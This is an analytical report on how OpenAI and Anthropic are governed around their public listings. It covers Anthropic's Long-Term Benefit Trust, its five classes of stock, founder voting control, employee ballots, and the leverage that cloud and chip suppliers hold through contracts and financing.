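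OpenAI has had some difficulty raising money privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In early November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put the amount raised at $11 billion. By 1 December OpenAI had reduced its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. The $1.25 trillion valuation is above the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted, so holding out for that figure can't fully explain the continued delay.

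If OpenAI listed its shares, Delaware law would let stockholders with much smaller stakes sue over the PBC's balancing duty. A listing would also show how much less public investors will pay for shares in a company they cannot control. Fried told Gioino that if the discount is large, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. California's attorney general could refuse, and OpenAI would then have to accept the lower price, stay private or go to court.

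## Anthropic, 2023 to 2026: a trust, five classes of stock and a public listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI was still waiting to go public. Buyers got a claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no influence over who runs it. Seven founders control the ordinary shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and employees vote on a few questions of their own.

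In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board held nearly all the legal power but still failed in its attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Anthropic instead split power among several groups, each of which can block some of what the others want.

### The trust before the listing

Stockholders normally still elect the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), and Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to change that. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have "the requisite accountability and incentives" for decisions whose consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic". After its Series C funding round, it created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust.

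The trust has room for five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its rules aim to keep them from having any financial interest in Anthropic. The founders helped to choose the first trustees (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Trustees now appoint new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

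A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees, and stockholders have little reason to complain about lax oversight that raises their returns. A right to sue over lax oversight might mainly attract plaintiffs with other motives, such as a competitor that bought shares to slow Anthropic down. But without that right, trustees who do nothing may never have to defend themselves.

The trust's power over the board grew in stages, starting with the right to elect only some of the directors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, gives September 2027 as the deadline for it to elect a majority. It gained the right to elect four of the seven directors early, in February 2026. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. Kingston judged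 that Anthropic had "kinda" kept its promise.

That majority lasted about a month. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was one of the stockholders' three, normally had the deciding vote in a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trust had the right to a majority but in practice could lose any vote that split along those lines. The trustees could have ended this situation by appointing a replacement, but the seat was still empty in late October, according to Ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch.

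The trustees can choose and remove directors and give advice. The pre-listing charter also entitled them to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which would give them time to act through the directors. But Anthropic's listing documents give the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, therefore exaggerates their direct power when it says the trust can stop company decisions.

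### The price of shares without control

As of 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares in its initial public offering (IPO) at $70 to $78 each. The next day it raised the price to $83 and the number of shares to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to 1.127 billion, according to Anthropic's closing notice.

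The initial public offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing stockholders who sold shares. overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026) also reports a $26.0 billion private sale of non-voting stock at the same price. The buyers were seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees and expenses. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

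OpenAI can use these numbers as a sign of how large a discount investors demand for shares without control. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the size of its offering, so the lack of control did not deter investors. It may still have lowered the price. Buyers might have paid $90 or $100 for the same shares with a real vote attached, but nobody can observe that price.

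The cash also protects Anthropic for a while from the kind of pressure SoftBank put on OpenAI. According to Zinner, contracts oblige Anthropic to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after 30 September 2026, which the new money more than covers. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. If revenue doesn't cover them, Anthropic will have to raise more money from investors or lenders, who can attach conditions.

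### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of stock. It describes its structure as "novel" on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed three days before the offering closed.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits | Whose power it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes | Nobody's, while the founders agree |
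| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A | Suppliers' |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No | Public investors' |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with an exception for one seat | No | Investors' and founders' |
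| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No | The trust's |

The general vote covers most questions that go to stockholders, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock, which venture investors usually buy, elected one of those three, and holders of common stock elected the other two. The founders now hold a majority of the votes for all three seats, so investors no longer elect a director of their own.

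Class F is unusual because it gives votes without ownership. At SpaceX, Musk's votes come from shares that also have monetary value, so he would lose some control if he sold enough of them. Anthropic's founders could sell or give away nearly all their ordinary stock and keep the 50.1 percent, and new Class A stock cannot dilute Class F. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's Class A holding at about 240 million shares. Together, the seven founders hold roughly 10 percent of the company, before they carry out their pledges to give most of it away.

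The founders' ordinary shares raise their combined share of the general vote from 50.1 percent to at least 57 percent, before any donations. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own public benefit fund together hold about a third of the company in non-voting stock, so at most about two-thirds can be Class A. The founders' 10 percent of the company is therefore at least 15 percent of Class A, which adds 7 or 8 points to their vote.

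Suppliers can't vote their Class N stock, but they keep their financial interest in Anthropic. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. If those were ordinary Class A shares, they would be among the largest blocks of votes not held by the founders. A Class N share generally turns into Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer can vote it. This presumably helps the shares keep their value.

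### Why Anthropic gave founders control

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that Anthropic wanted to help insulate Amodei and the other founders from shareholder pressure. In the filing, Anthropic says it believes its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

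Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, objects that public shareholders must take this on faith because their votes can't change it. Wise also notes that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, has no part in the founders' share. Who counts as a steward therefore depends partly on who was involved when the arrangement was drawn up.

Founder control is common, so investors had little reason to be shocked. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class had trailed by 2.4. This may only mean that the most promising companies can impose the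 worst voting terms on investors. The data also cover only returns, and a founder who keeps control can produce excellent returns while abandoning the company's mission.

Founder control removes one source of amoral drift, but it does not stop founders who themselves want to drift. The trust has to deal with that possibility, and its ability to do so depends on a few voting rules that are easier to understand through examples.

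### A public shareholder campaign

Suppose a hedge fund thinks Anthropic releases its models too slowly. It buys Class A stock, nominates candidates for the three seats that stockholders fill, and persuades every outside investor to support them.

The fund loses all three board seats even if every Class A holder supports it, because Class A stock carries 49.9 percent of the vote and the founders' company casts the other 50.1 percent for its own candidates. If the fund won those seats, the trust would still choose the other four directors. The bidder in Hart and Zingales's model would also fail here, because someone could buy every Class A share and still not elect a single director. Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they generally could not affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

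Public investors can still sue over the directors' balancing duty. Now that Anthropic is listed, they need only $2 million of stock, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price and a tiny fraction of the company. The listing therefore lets many more people sue, including investors who care about safety. But Delaware's standard is so forgiving that directors would probably win whether or not the plaintiff cared about safety.

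Shareholders can also sell. A falling share price doesn't reduce Anthropic's cash, but it makes raising money through the next share sale more expensive. It also lowers the wealth of every employee with stock, and those employees can quit. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Under the voting rules, shareholders cannot take that authority away, which is fairly reassuring. But the rules don't determine how executives or staff would behave after their own stock had lost a third of its value.

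### A contested director and the employee ballot

The trust chooses three of its four directors without needing anyone's approval. The fourth, whom Anthropic calls the "designated" director, follows a different procedure. As Ifeng describes it:

1. The trust names its candidate for the seat.
2. The board's nominating committee approves or refuses the candidate.
3. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees decide the matter in a vote.

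The same procedure applies if the trust wants to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

The founders elect three directors and the trust freely picks another three, so the designated director has the deciding vote when the two sides disagree. Suppose the trustees come to think that the company is taking reckless risks and that their designated director keeps siding with the founders. They try to replace that director, but the committee refuses, the employees back the committee, and the director stays. The founders' side keeps its majority of four to three, even though the trust nominally elected four members of the board.

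Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is right about this seat, which is often enough to overrule the trust. As a general statement it is a little too strong, since employees can reject the trust's choice but neither they nor the founders seem able to name someone else. Rejection may still be all the founders need, because an empty seat leaves a board of six, which can tie at three votes each. If the new charter kept the old rule on ties, Amodei would usually break them.

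Anthropic is a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a fully independent nominating committee. If Anthropic uses that exemption, a founder could sit on the committee that decides whether to refuse the trust's candidate.

It is unclear whether the ballot protects the mission or gives a veto to people who own a lot of stock. Anthropic tried to separate the vote from money. Class E stock has no claim on profits, and an employee who goes to work for a rival loses it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. But the people who hold Class E often hold ordinary stock as well. Suppose two employees expect a cautious director to reduce Anthropic's value by 5 percent. If the director took office, the one with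 $10 million of ordinary stock would expect to lose $500,000, and the one with $200,000 would expect to lose $10,000. Both might believe in the mission equally, but the first would have to care fifty times as much about the harm that caution would prevent before voting for it.

Even so, it is easier to act on conscience in a ballot than in a takeover bid or the OpenAI staff letter. A small shareholder who sells to a harmful bidder gets the premium whether or not that sale decides the outcome. In a ballot, an employee's vote affects both the value of their stock and any harm only if it changes the result. A small chance of casting the deciding vote reduces both considerations equally, so the employee can weigh them as though the decision were theirs alone. The ballot also concerns one director, whereas OpenAI's employees had to choose between the board and the likely end of the company, with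 colleagues watching to see who signed.

Employees are worth involving because they know more about the company than trustees who meet part-time, and some of them joined because of its stated purpose. If future trustees misunderstood the technology, or came under the influence of a government or competitor, an employee vote could keep a sound director in place. OpenAI's staff surprised its directors in 2023, and directors who might face an employee ballot would have more reason to explain themselves.

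The committee can appeal to employees against the trust, but the trust has no matching right to appeal to them against the founders, for example over the three directors whom the founders elect. The ballot therefore checks the mission guardians more than the people most likely to be running the company. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a somewhat broader plan, in which employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections. Those other votes may do more for the mission than the vote on the designated director.

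### A deadlock among the founders

The founders' company casts its 50.1 percent of the votes as a block, and a majority of its seven members decides how. The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can therefore outvote all the other stockholders. At 240 million shares each, those four would together own less than 6 percent of Anthropic.

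Seven people who all vote yes or no can't deadlock. A deadlock requires somebody to abstain or leave, or a choice among more than two options. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a candidate for the board. The founders' share must then follow the Class A vote. If 60 percent of Class A votes go to the candidate, so do 60 percent of the founders' votes:

0.6 × 49.9 + 0.6 × 50.1 = 60 percent.

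The Class A vote decides the election. The hedge fund's campaign can succeed only in this situation, and it can win at most three seats because the trust still elects the other four.

The founders' own Class A shares also count in that vote, and they cancel out if the two sides hold equal amounts. But according to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic stock have irrevocably given the chief executive, Amodei, the right to vote it. Those votes make no difference when the founders agree, because the founders win anyway, but they could decide a deadlock in favor of Amodei's side.

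The rule probably encourages the founders to settle their disagreements in private. A founder who refuses to compromise risks leaving the decision to hedge funds and index funds, whose views on safety may be worse than any colleague's. The rule therefore protects well against investors, but it also gives a dissenting founder a reason to go along with the majority.

The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have been members of their company for 90 days, so five must leave before it ends. Until then, each departure leaves control with fewer people, and when only three remain, any two can decide how to cast 50.1 percent of the vote. After the founders' share lapses, Class A stockholders elect three directors and the trust, whose share does not expire, elects four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust would be stronger, since the investors'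 directors would lack the founders' authority with the staff. But public shareholders would have real influence on the board for the first time, and could seek a fourth vote from the designated director.

Lichtenberg took the deadlock and expiry rules from the filing of 26 October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its cover describes the five classes in the same way as the amendment of 17 November, apart from a slight change in when Class E would be created. Zinner's account of the final prospectus confirms the 50.1 percent, the division of seats and the extra approval for one of the trust's directors. Since these terms stayed the same, Anthropic probably did not rewrite the deadlock and expiry rules in the last few days before the final prospectus.

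### Can investors still remove the trust?

Anthropic's investors accepted the trust in 2023 partly because they could override it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who helped to design the trust, explains that this takes a large enough supermajority of stockholders. The required supermajority was to grow as the trustees gained experience and the technology became more powerful. There needed to be some way to stop what the article calls "a kind of modest experiment". Fried and Reiter, writing before the listing, treat this power as the main difference between Anthropic's guardians and OpenAI's, whom investors cannot remove.

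Critics thought the safeguard might defeat the trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the terms or showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Its follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found the voting thresholds for changing the trust's powers in the company's charter, but this reassured its author only slightly.

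By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found no provision in it that let stockholders override the trust. Stockholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. Any power to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that was still secret. Anthropic published it with its filing later that month.

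It is unclear whether the removal power survived the listing and, if it did, whether it changed. Much would depend on the wording, because outside investors may no longer be able to meet a threshold they could once have met. A hypothetical threshold of 75 percent, applied to the approximate holdings above, illustrates this.

| Stock that counts towards the 75 percent | Can other stockholders remove the trust without the founders? | Who else could block removal? |
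|---|---|---|
| The general vote, including Class F | No. They have less than 49.9 percent. | Holders of just over half of Class A |
| Class A only | Possibly, if nearly nine-tenths of the Class A stock outside the founders' hands supports it | Any group with more than a quarter of Class A |
| Classes A and N, by number of shares | Possibly, if about five-sixths of the stock outside the founders' hands supports it | Amazon and Google together |

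Under the first version, the investors' safeguard comes close to being the founders' instead. Holders of the other 49.9 percent cannot reach any majority threshold by themselves. The founders could reach 75 percent with about half of Class A, some of which they already hold. Investors who wanted higher profits might gladly help them remove a cautious trust. This is the worst combination for the mission, because the people the trust is supposed to oversee would hold most of the votes needed to abolish it.

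Excluding Class F would be a better rule for investors, and arguably for the mission. The founders could not then remove the trust with the support of a bare majority of outsiders, although investors acting together still could. Counting Class N would make two suppliers decisive on the question that matters most for control, even though Anthropic chose to give them stock without votes.

According to Stokel-Walker, any change to Anthropic's structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. If this applies to the trust too, the removal power is hard to use, and Fried and Reiter's case for it is weaker. They want investors to be able to stop guardians who do too much, but after the listing, investors may depend on the founders to stop such guardians.

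### Who restrains the founders

On paper, the trust's four directors can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, because they are a majority of the board and a board majority can normally do this without asking stockholders. The founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote gives them no right to remove the trust's directors. A founder who ran Anthropic recklessly could therefore lose the job of chief executive while keeping a share of the general vote.

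The trustees need to be willing to use that power and able to recognise when they should. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders, who had a role in choosing the first trustees, may have found people committed to the mission or people too close to those they oversee. Existing trustees choose later ones, so the founders' influence should fade unless each generation picks people much like itself.

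In October 2026 there were four trustees and one empty seat. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz calls this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Judging by the trustees' careers, the criticism seems fair. Their experience equips them well to notice if a chief executive is hiding things from the board, but less well to judge whether a test of a new model was adequate. For that, they would have to rely on people at the company or hire their own experts.

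It is also unclear how a dispute over a dangerous model would reach the trust's directors. Sharma writes that Anthropic's filing shows who can pause a release. Frazier said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" that such decisions go to the board. Both could be right if executives have the authority to pause. In that case the founders, several of whom run the company, would usually decide first, and the directors would have to find out and intervene.

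Fried's advice to Fortune about OpenAI also applies to Anthropic: "You have to look beyond who are the people there now". Anthropic's rules rely heavily on trust in the present founders, even as their number falls from seven to three. The founders also keep control of the general vote after giving away most of their money. Giving it away weakens their financial motive to neglect the mission, but other motives, such as pride or the wish to beat a rival, don't depend on how much stock they own.

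The trust's directors could at least act before any stockholder vote. If all four voted to dismiss Amodei, the founders could not use their 50.1 percent to reverse the decision. OpenAI's directors had the same legal power in November 2023, but the staff defeated them by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on one director, but their Class E stock does not prevent them from making the same threat.

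## Cloud and chip suppliers as investors in OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's cloud suppliers, like its employees, could stop it from operating. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company, all in non-voting stock, and they also rent it many of the computers that train and run Claude. Microsoft supplies OpenAI and owns part of it. Owning stock gives these companies a reason to want profit, but their power to insist on it comes mostly from the computing contracts.

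### How a supplier can press without a vote

Computing capacity for AI has been scarce for years, and moving between suppliers is slow. The US Federal Trade Commission staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives OpenAI as an example. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Software written for one kind of AI chip may also need rewriting for another, and at the time of the study, Amazon and Google offered the chips they design only on their own clouds.

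A hypothetical AI company has 100 units of computing capacity. It uses 40 to train new models and 60 to serve customers, and each unit serving customers earns $1 billion a year. One supplier has no votes but provides 40 of the 100 units, which would take a year to replace. If that supplier withdrew, the company would have to stop training for a year or give up $40 billion of revenue.

The supplier now asks the company to launch a model before its safety team is ready. The directors think that agreeing would do $5 billion of harm. If they see a one in four chance that the supplier will withdraw if they refuse, refusing costs $10 billion on average, so they agree. They would agree at any chance above 12.5 percent. If the supplier provided only 10 units, refusing at the same one in four chance would cost $2.5 billion on average, so they would refuse.

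A long contract takes away much of a supplier's power over an AI company, because withdrawing would breach it. The supplier regains that power when the company wants something the contract doesn't promise, such as a renewal, extra capacity or leniency over a missed target. A supplier also loses less from ending a deal when computing equipment is scarce. FTC staff quoted internal documents in which one cloud company said that if its AI partner could not pay, it could resell the equipment or use it itself.

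Many suppliers have other roles too. A supplier that also lends the company money can refuse to relax the loan's terms, and one that distributes the company's models can steer customers towards its own. A supplier that is also a competitor may even gain when the company falls behind.

### Microsoft and OpenAI since October 2025

As part of the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing business before other suppliers could.

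OpenAI had already agreed that summer to use Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI also expanded a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, index.vn reported. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

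On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again. The table combines OpenAI's announcement with details from heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. API products are those that other companies build into their own software.

| Term | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
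|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products only on Azure, other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive, with rights lasting to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20 percent of revenue | A share of revenue until 2030, with a limit on the total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

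Microsoft lost its exclusivity but kept its licence to OpenAI's models, which matters more in a serious dispute. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Until 2032 Microsoft can keep selling products built on OpenAI's models even if the two companies fall out. It is also developing its own advanced models (Sweezy 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*), so it will probably need OpenAI less over time.

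### Anthropic's suppliers and lenders

Anthropic had to publish its computing commitments before it could list its shares, so outsiders know far more about them than about OpenAI's. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion of signed computing contracts for Anthropic and $730.4 billion for OpenAI. These totals include some maximum amounts that the companies may never spend. The article lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable.

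The minimum purchase figures below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and are based on a version of the filing that preceded the final prospectus. The stockholding figures and most of the financing figures come from Zinner's account of the final prospectus.

| Supplier | Minimum purchases | Stock after the listing | Further financing available |
|---|---|---|---|
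| Google | $121.3 billion | 13.4 percent | $10 billion, with conditions |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 14.6 percent | See below |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Bought in the private sale | None that Zinner mentions |
| Broadcom | Rent for chips | About $1 billion, bought in the private sale | Up to $42 billion in notes |

Anthropic owes the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver. It can end the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic's own customers owe no minimum and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

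Amazon did not join the private sale. It received most of its stock by converting notes, a form of debt, into 1.84 billion shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon said in a quarterly report, cited in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, that it had $15 billion left to provide under a financing arrangement. The arrangement ends 30 months after a "liquidity event", which presumably includes the listing.

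Google's financing is the most worrying for Anthropic's mission. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the public contract. If Anthropic held back a profitable model on safety grounds and missed a target, it could lose some of that money even if nobody at Google objected to the delay. The listing reduced this pressure because Google's purchase of about $10 billion of stock counted towards the $20 billion of conditional financing it still had to provide. Anthropic now has that half in cash, with no conditions attached.

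The chip designer AMD made a similar exchange. It had promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and it paid $2.5 billion early.

Broadcom is a superstakeholder that supplies Google-designed AI chips and also lends Anthropic money. Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can pay its chip rent with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest if issued in normal conditions and 13 percent if issued during a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent would become about $1.56 billion after five years at the normal rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. A company that had fallen behind on its obligations would therefore pay more to borrow when it most needed to. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom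 will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

A further $63 billion comes from outside lenders. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the chips' resale value, up to the amount provided by the lenders who are repaid first. Broadcom would probably lose money if Anthropic stopped paying rent and nobody else wanted the chips.

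### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to answer questions and hand over documents in January 2024. Its staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents supplied up to September 2024. They withheld many details to protect trade secrets, so they attributed most findings to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

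- **Control.** At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the AI developer. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
- **Releases.** At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those it sold directly. It could not launch a new model through its own service first.
- **Business information.** One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI developers would need.
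- **Technology.** Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, sometimes with the right to sell it. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

These rights could leave a supplier better informed than a mission guardian. Two of OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, while a cloud company with weekly figures could quickly see whether a delayed product was costing money. But the FTC staff also found that suppliers varied in how they used their consultation and control rights, and did not describe a supplier vetoing a safety decision or forcing a launch. The rule about releases might even delay a launch, because the developer would have to wait until its model was ready on the partner's cloud.

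Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican member of the commission, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible future effects. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he said that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". His criticism of the predictions is fair, but it doesn't cast doubt on the contract terms, which he thought the public deserved to understand. The age of the findings is now a bigger problem, because Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement twice since the staff collected their evidence.

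### How well the restraints work

Non-voting stock prevents Amazon and Google from voting in board elections but does not affect their contracts. Google's revenue targets would work the same way if Google owned no stock.

Giving up a board observer seat probably limits an investor's influence even less. An observer attends meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. That kept Microsoft out of the room when directors discussed the chief executive or a delayed model. But according to the FTC study, a spokesperson said that OpenAI would still share information with Microsoft and would hold regular meetings with its stakeholders.

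Using several suppliers is more promising because it reduces the damage any one of them can do. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and says this makes its service more resilient. In May 2026 Anthropic announced agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five, as well as access to SpaceX's chips. OpenAI's experience provides some evidence that having alternatives improves a company's bargaining position. Microsoft gave up its remaining exclusivity two months after OpenAI's deal with Amazon, although in return it stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue.

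An AI company can be less diversified than its list of suppliers suggests. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom, for example, is for a single line of chips. Nvidia and AMD both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a company that buys from both still depends on TSMC's factories. Minimum purchases also make it expensive to switch suppliers. If Anthropic stopped using Google's cloud because of a disagreement over safety, it would still owe Google the rest of the $121.3 billion, unless Google had broken the contract.

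The same few suppliers serve both companies. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and has agreed to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft now holds stock in both. If one of these suppliers had a dispute with Anthropic, it might be able to sell the capacity to OpenAI, so it would lose less money by carrying out a threat to withdraw.

A company that owns its data centres doesn't have to satisfy a cloud provider. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, about an eighteenth of its total commitments. It would still need to buy chips and electricity, and if it borrowed to pay for the buildings, it would have to satisfy lenders instead. Owned capacity is most useful as a reserve. In the earlier example, 20 units that nobody else controlled would let the company continue half its training after losing its main supplier, without turning away any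 customers.

Competition authorities could in principle forbid exclusive contracts or limit how much confidential information a supplier receives, but so far they have mostly investigated. The American study was not a law enforcement case and could not impose conditions. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025), a law firm's analysis, described the study's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and closed both. Even a successful case would protect competition but not necessarily the mission, because an authority that made it easier to change suppliers would have no reason to care whether the company used that freedom to be more cautious.

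### Has a supplier used this power?

Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff is still the clearest case of a supplier helping to overrule a board, and it did not involve cutting off computing. The other documented uses of supplier leverage are commercial. Index.vn reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April 2026 memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. Her complaint shows that exclusivity restricted OpenAI's sales and that Microsoft held OpenAI to terms it had agreed to.

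There is no public record of a supplier threatening to withhold capacity unless OpenAI or Anthropic weakened a safety policy. Zinner similarly notes that the suppliers' rights in Anthropic's contracts are not evidence that anyone has used them to apply pressure. The lack of a public record is only modestly reassuring, because such a conversation would happen in private. It might also need no explicit threat, since an executive who knows that a contract is up for renewal can work out what the supplier would like.

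Suppliers also have strong reasons to want a stable customer. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was owed another $6.0 billion (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In a single later quarter, it received about $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11 percent of its total revenue (24matins, 2026, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) relays an estimate that OpenAI accounts for most of Microsoft's AI revenue. Shutting OpenAI down would therefore badly hurt a supplier in Microsoft's position.

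Owning stock makes a supplier's threat to withdraw even less believable. If Amazon cut off Anthropic and the share price fell 20 percent below the offer price, Amazon would lose about $30.6 billion on the shares from its notes alone, plus any lost sales. A supplier without stock would lose only the sales. In the superstakeholder argument, a supplier's share of future profits is a danger to the mission. That share does give the supplier a reason to oppose expensive caution, but it also increases what the supplier would lose by withdrawing, the threat that would make its opposition effective.

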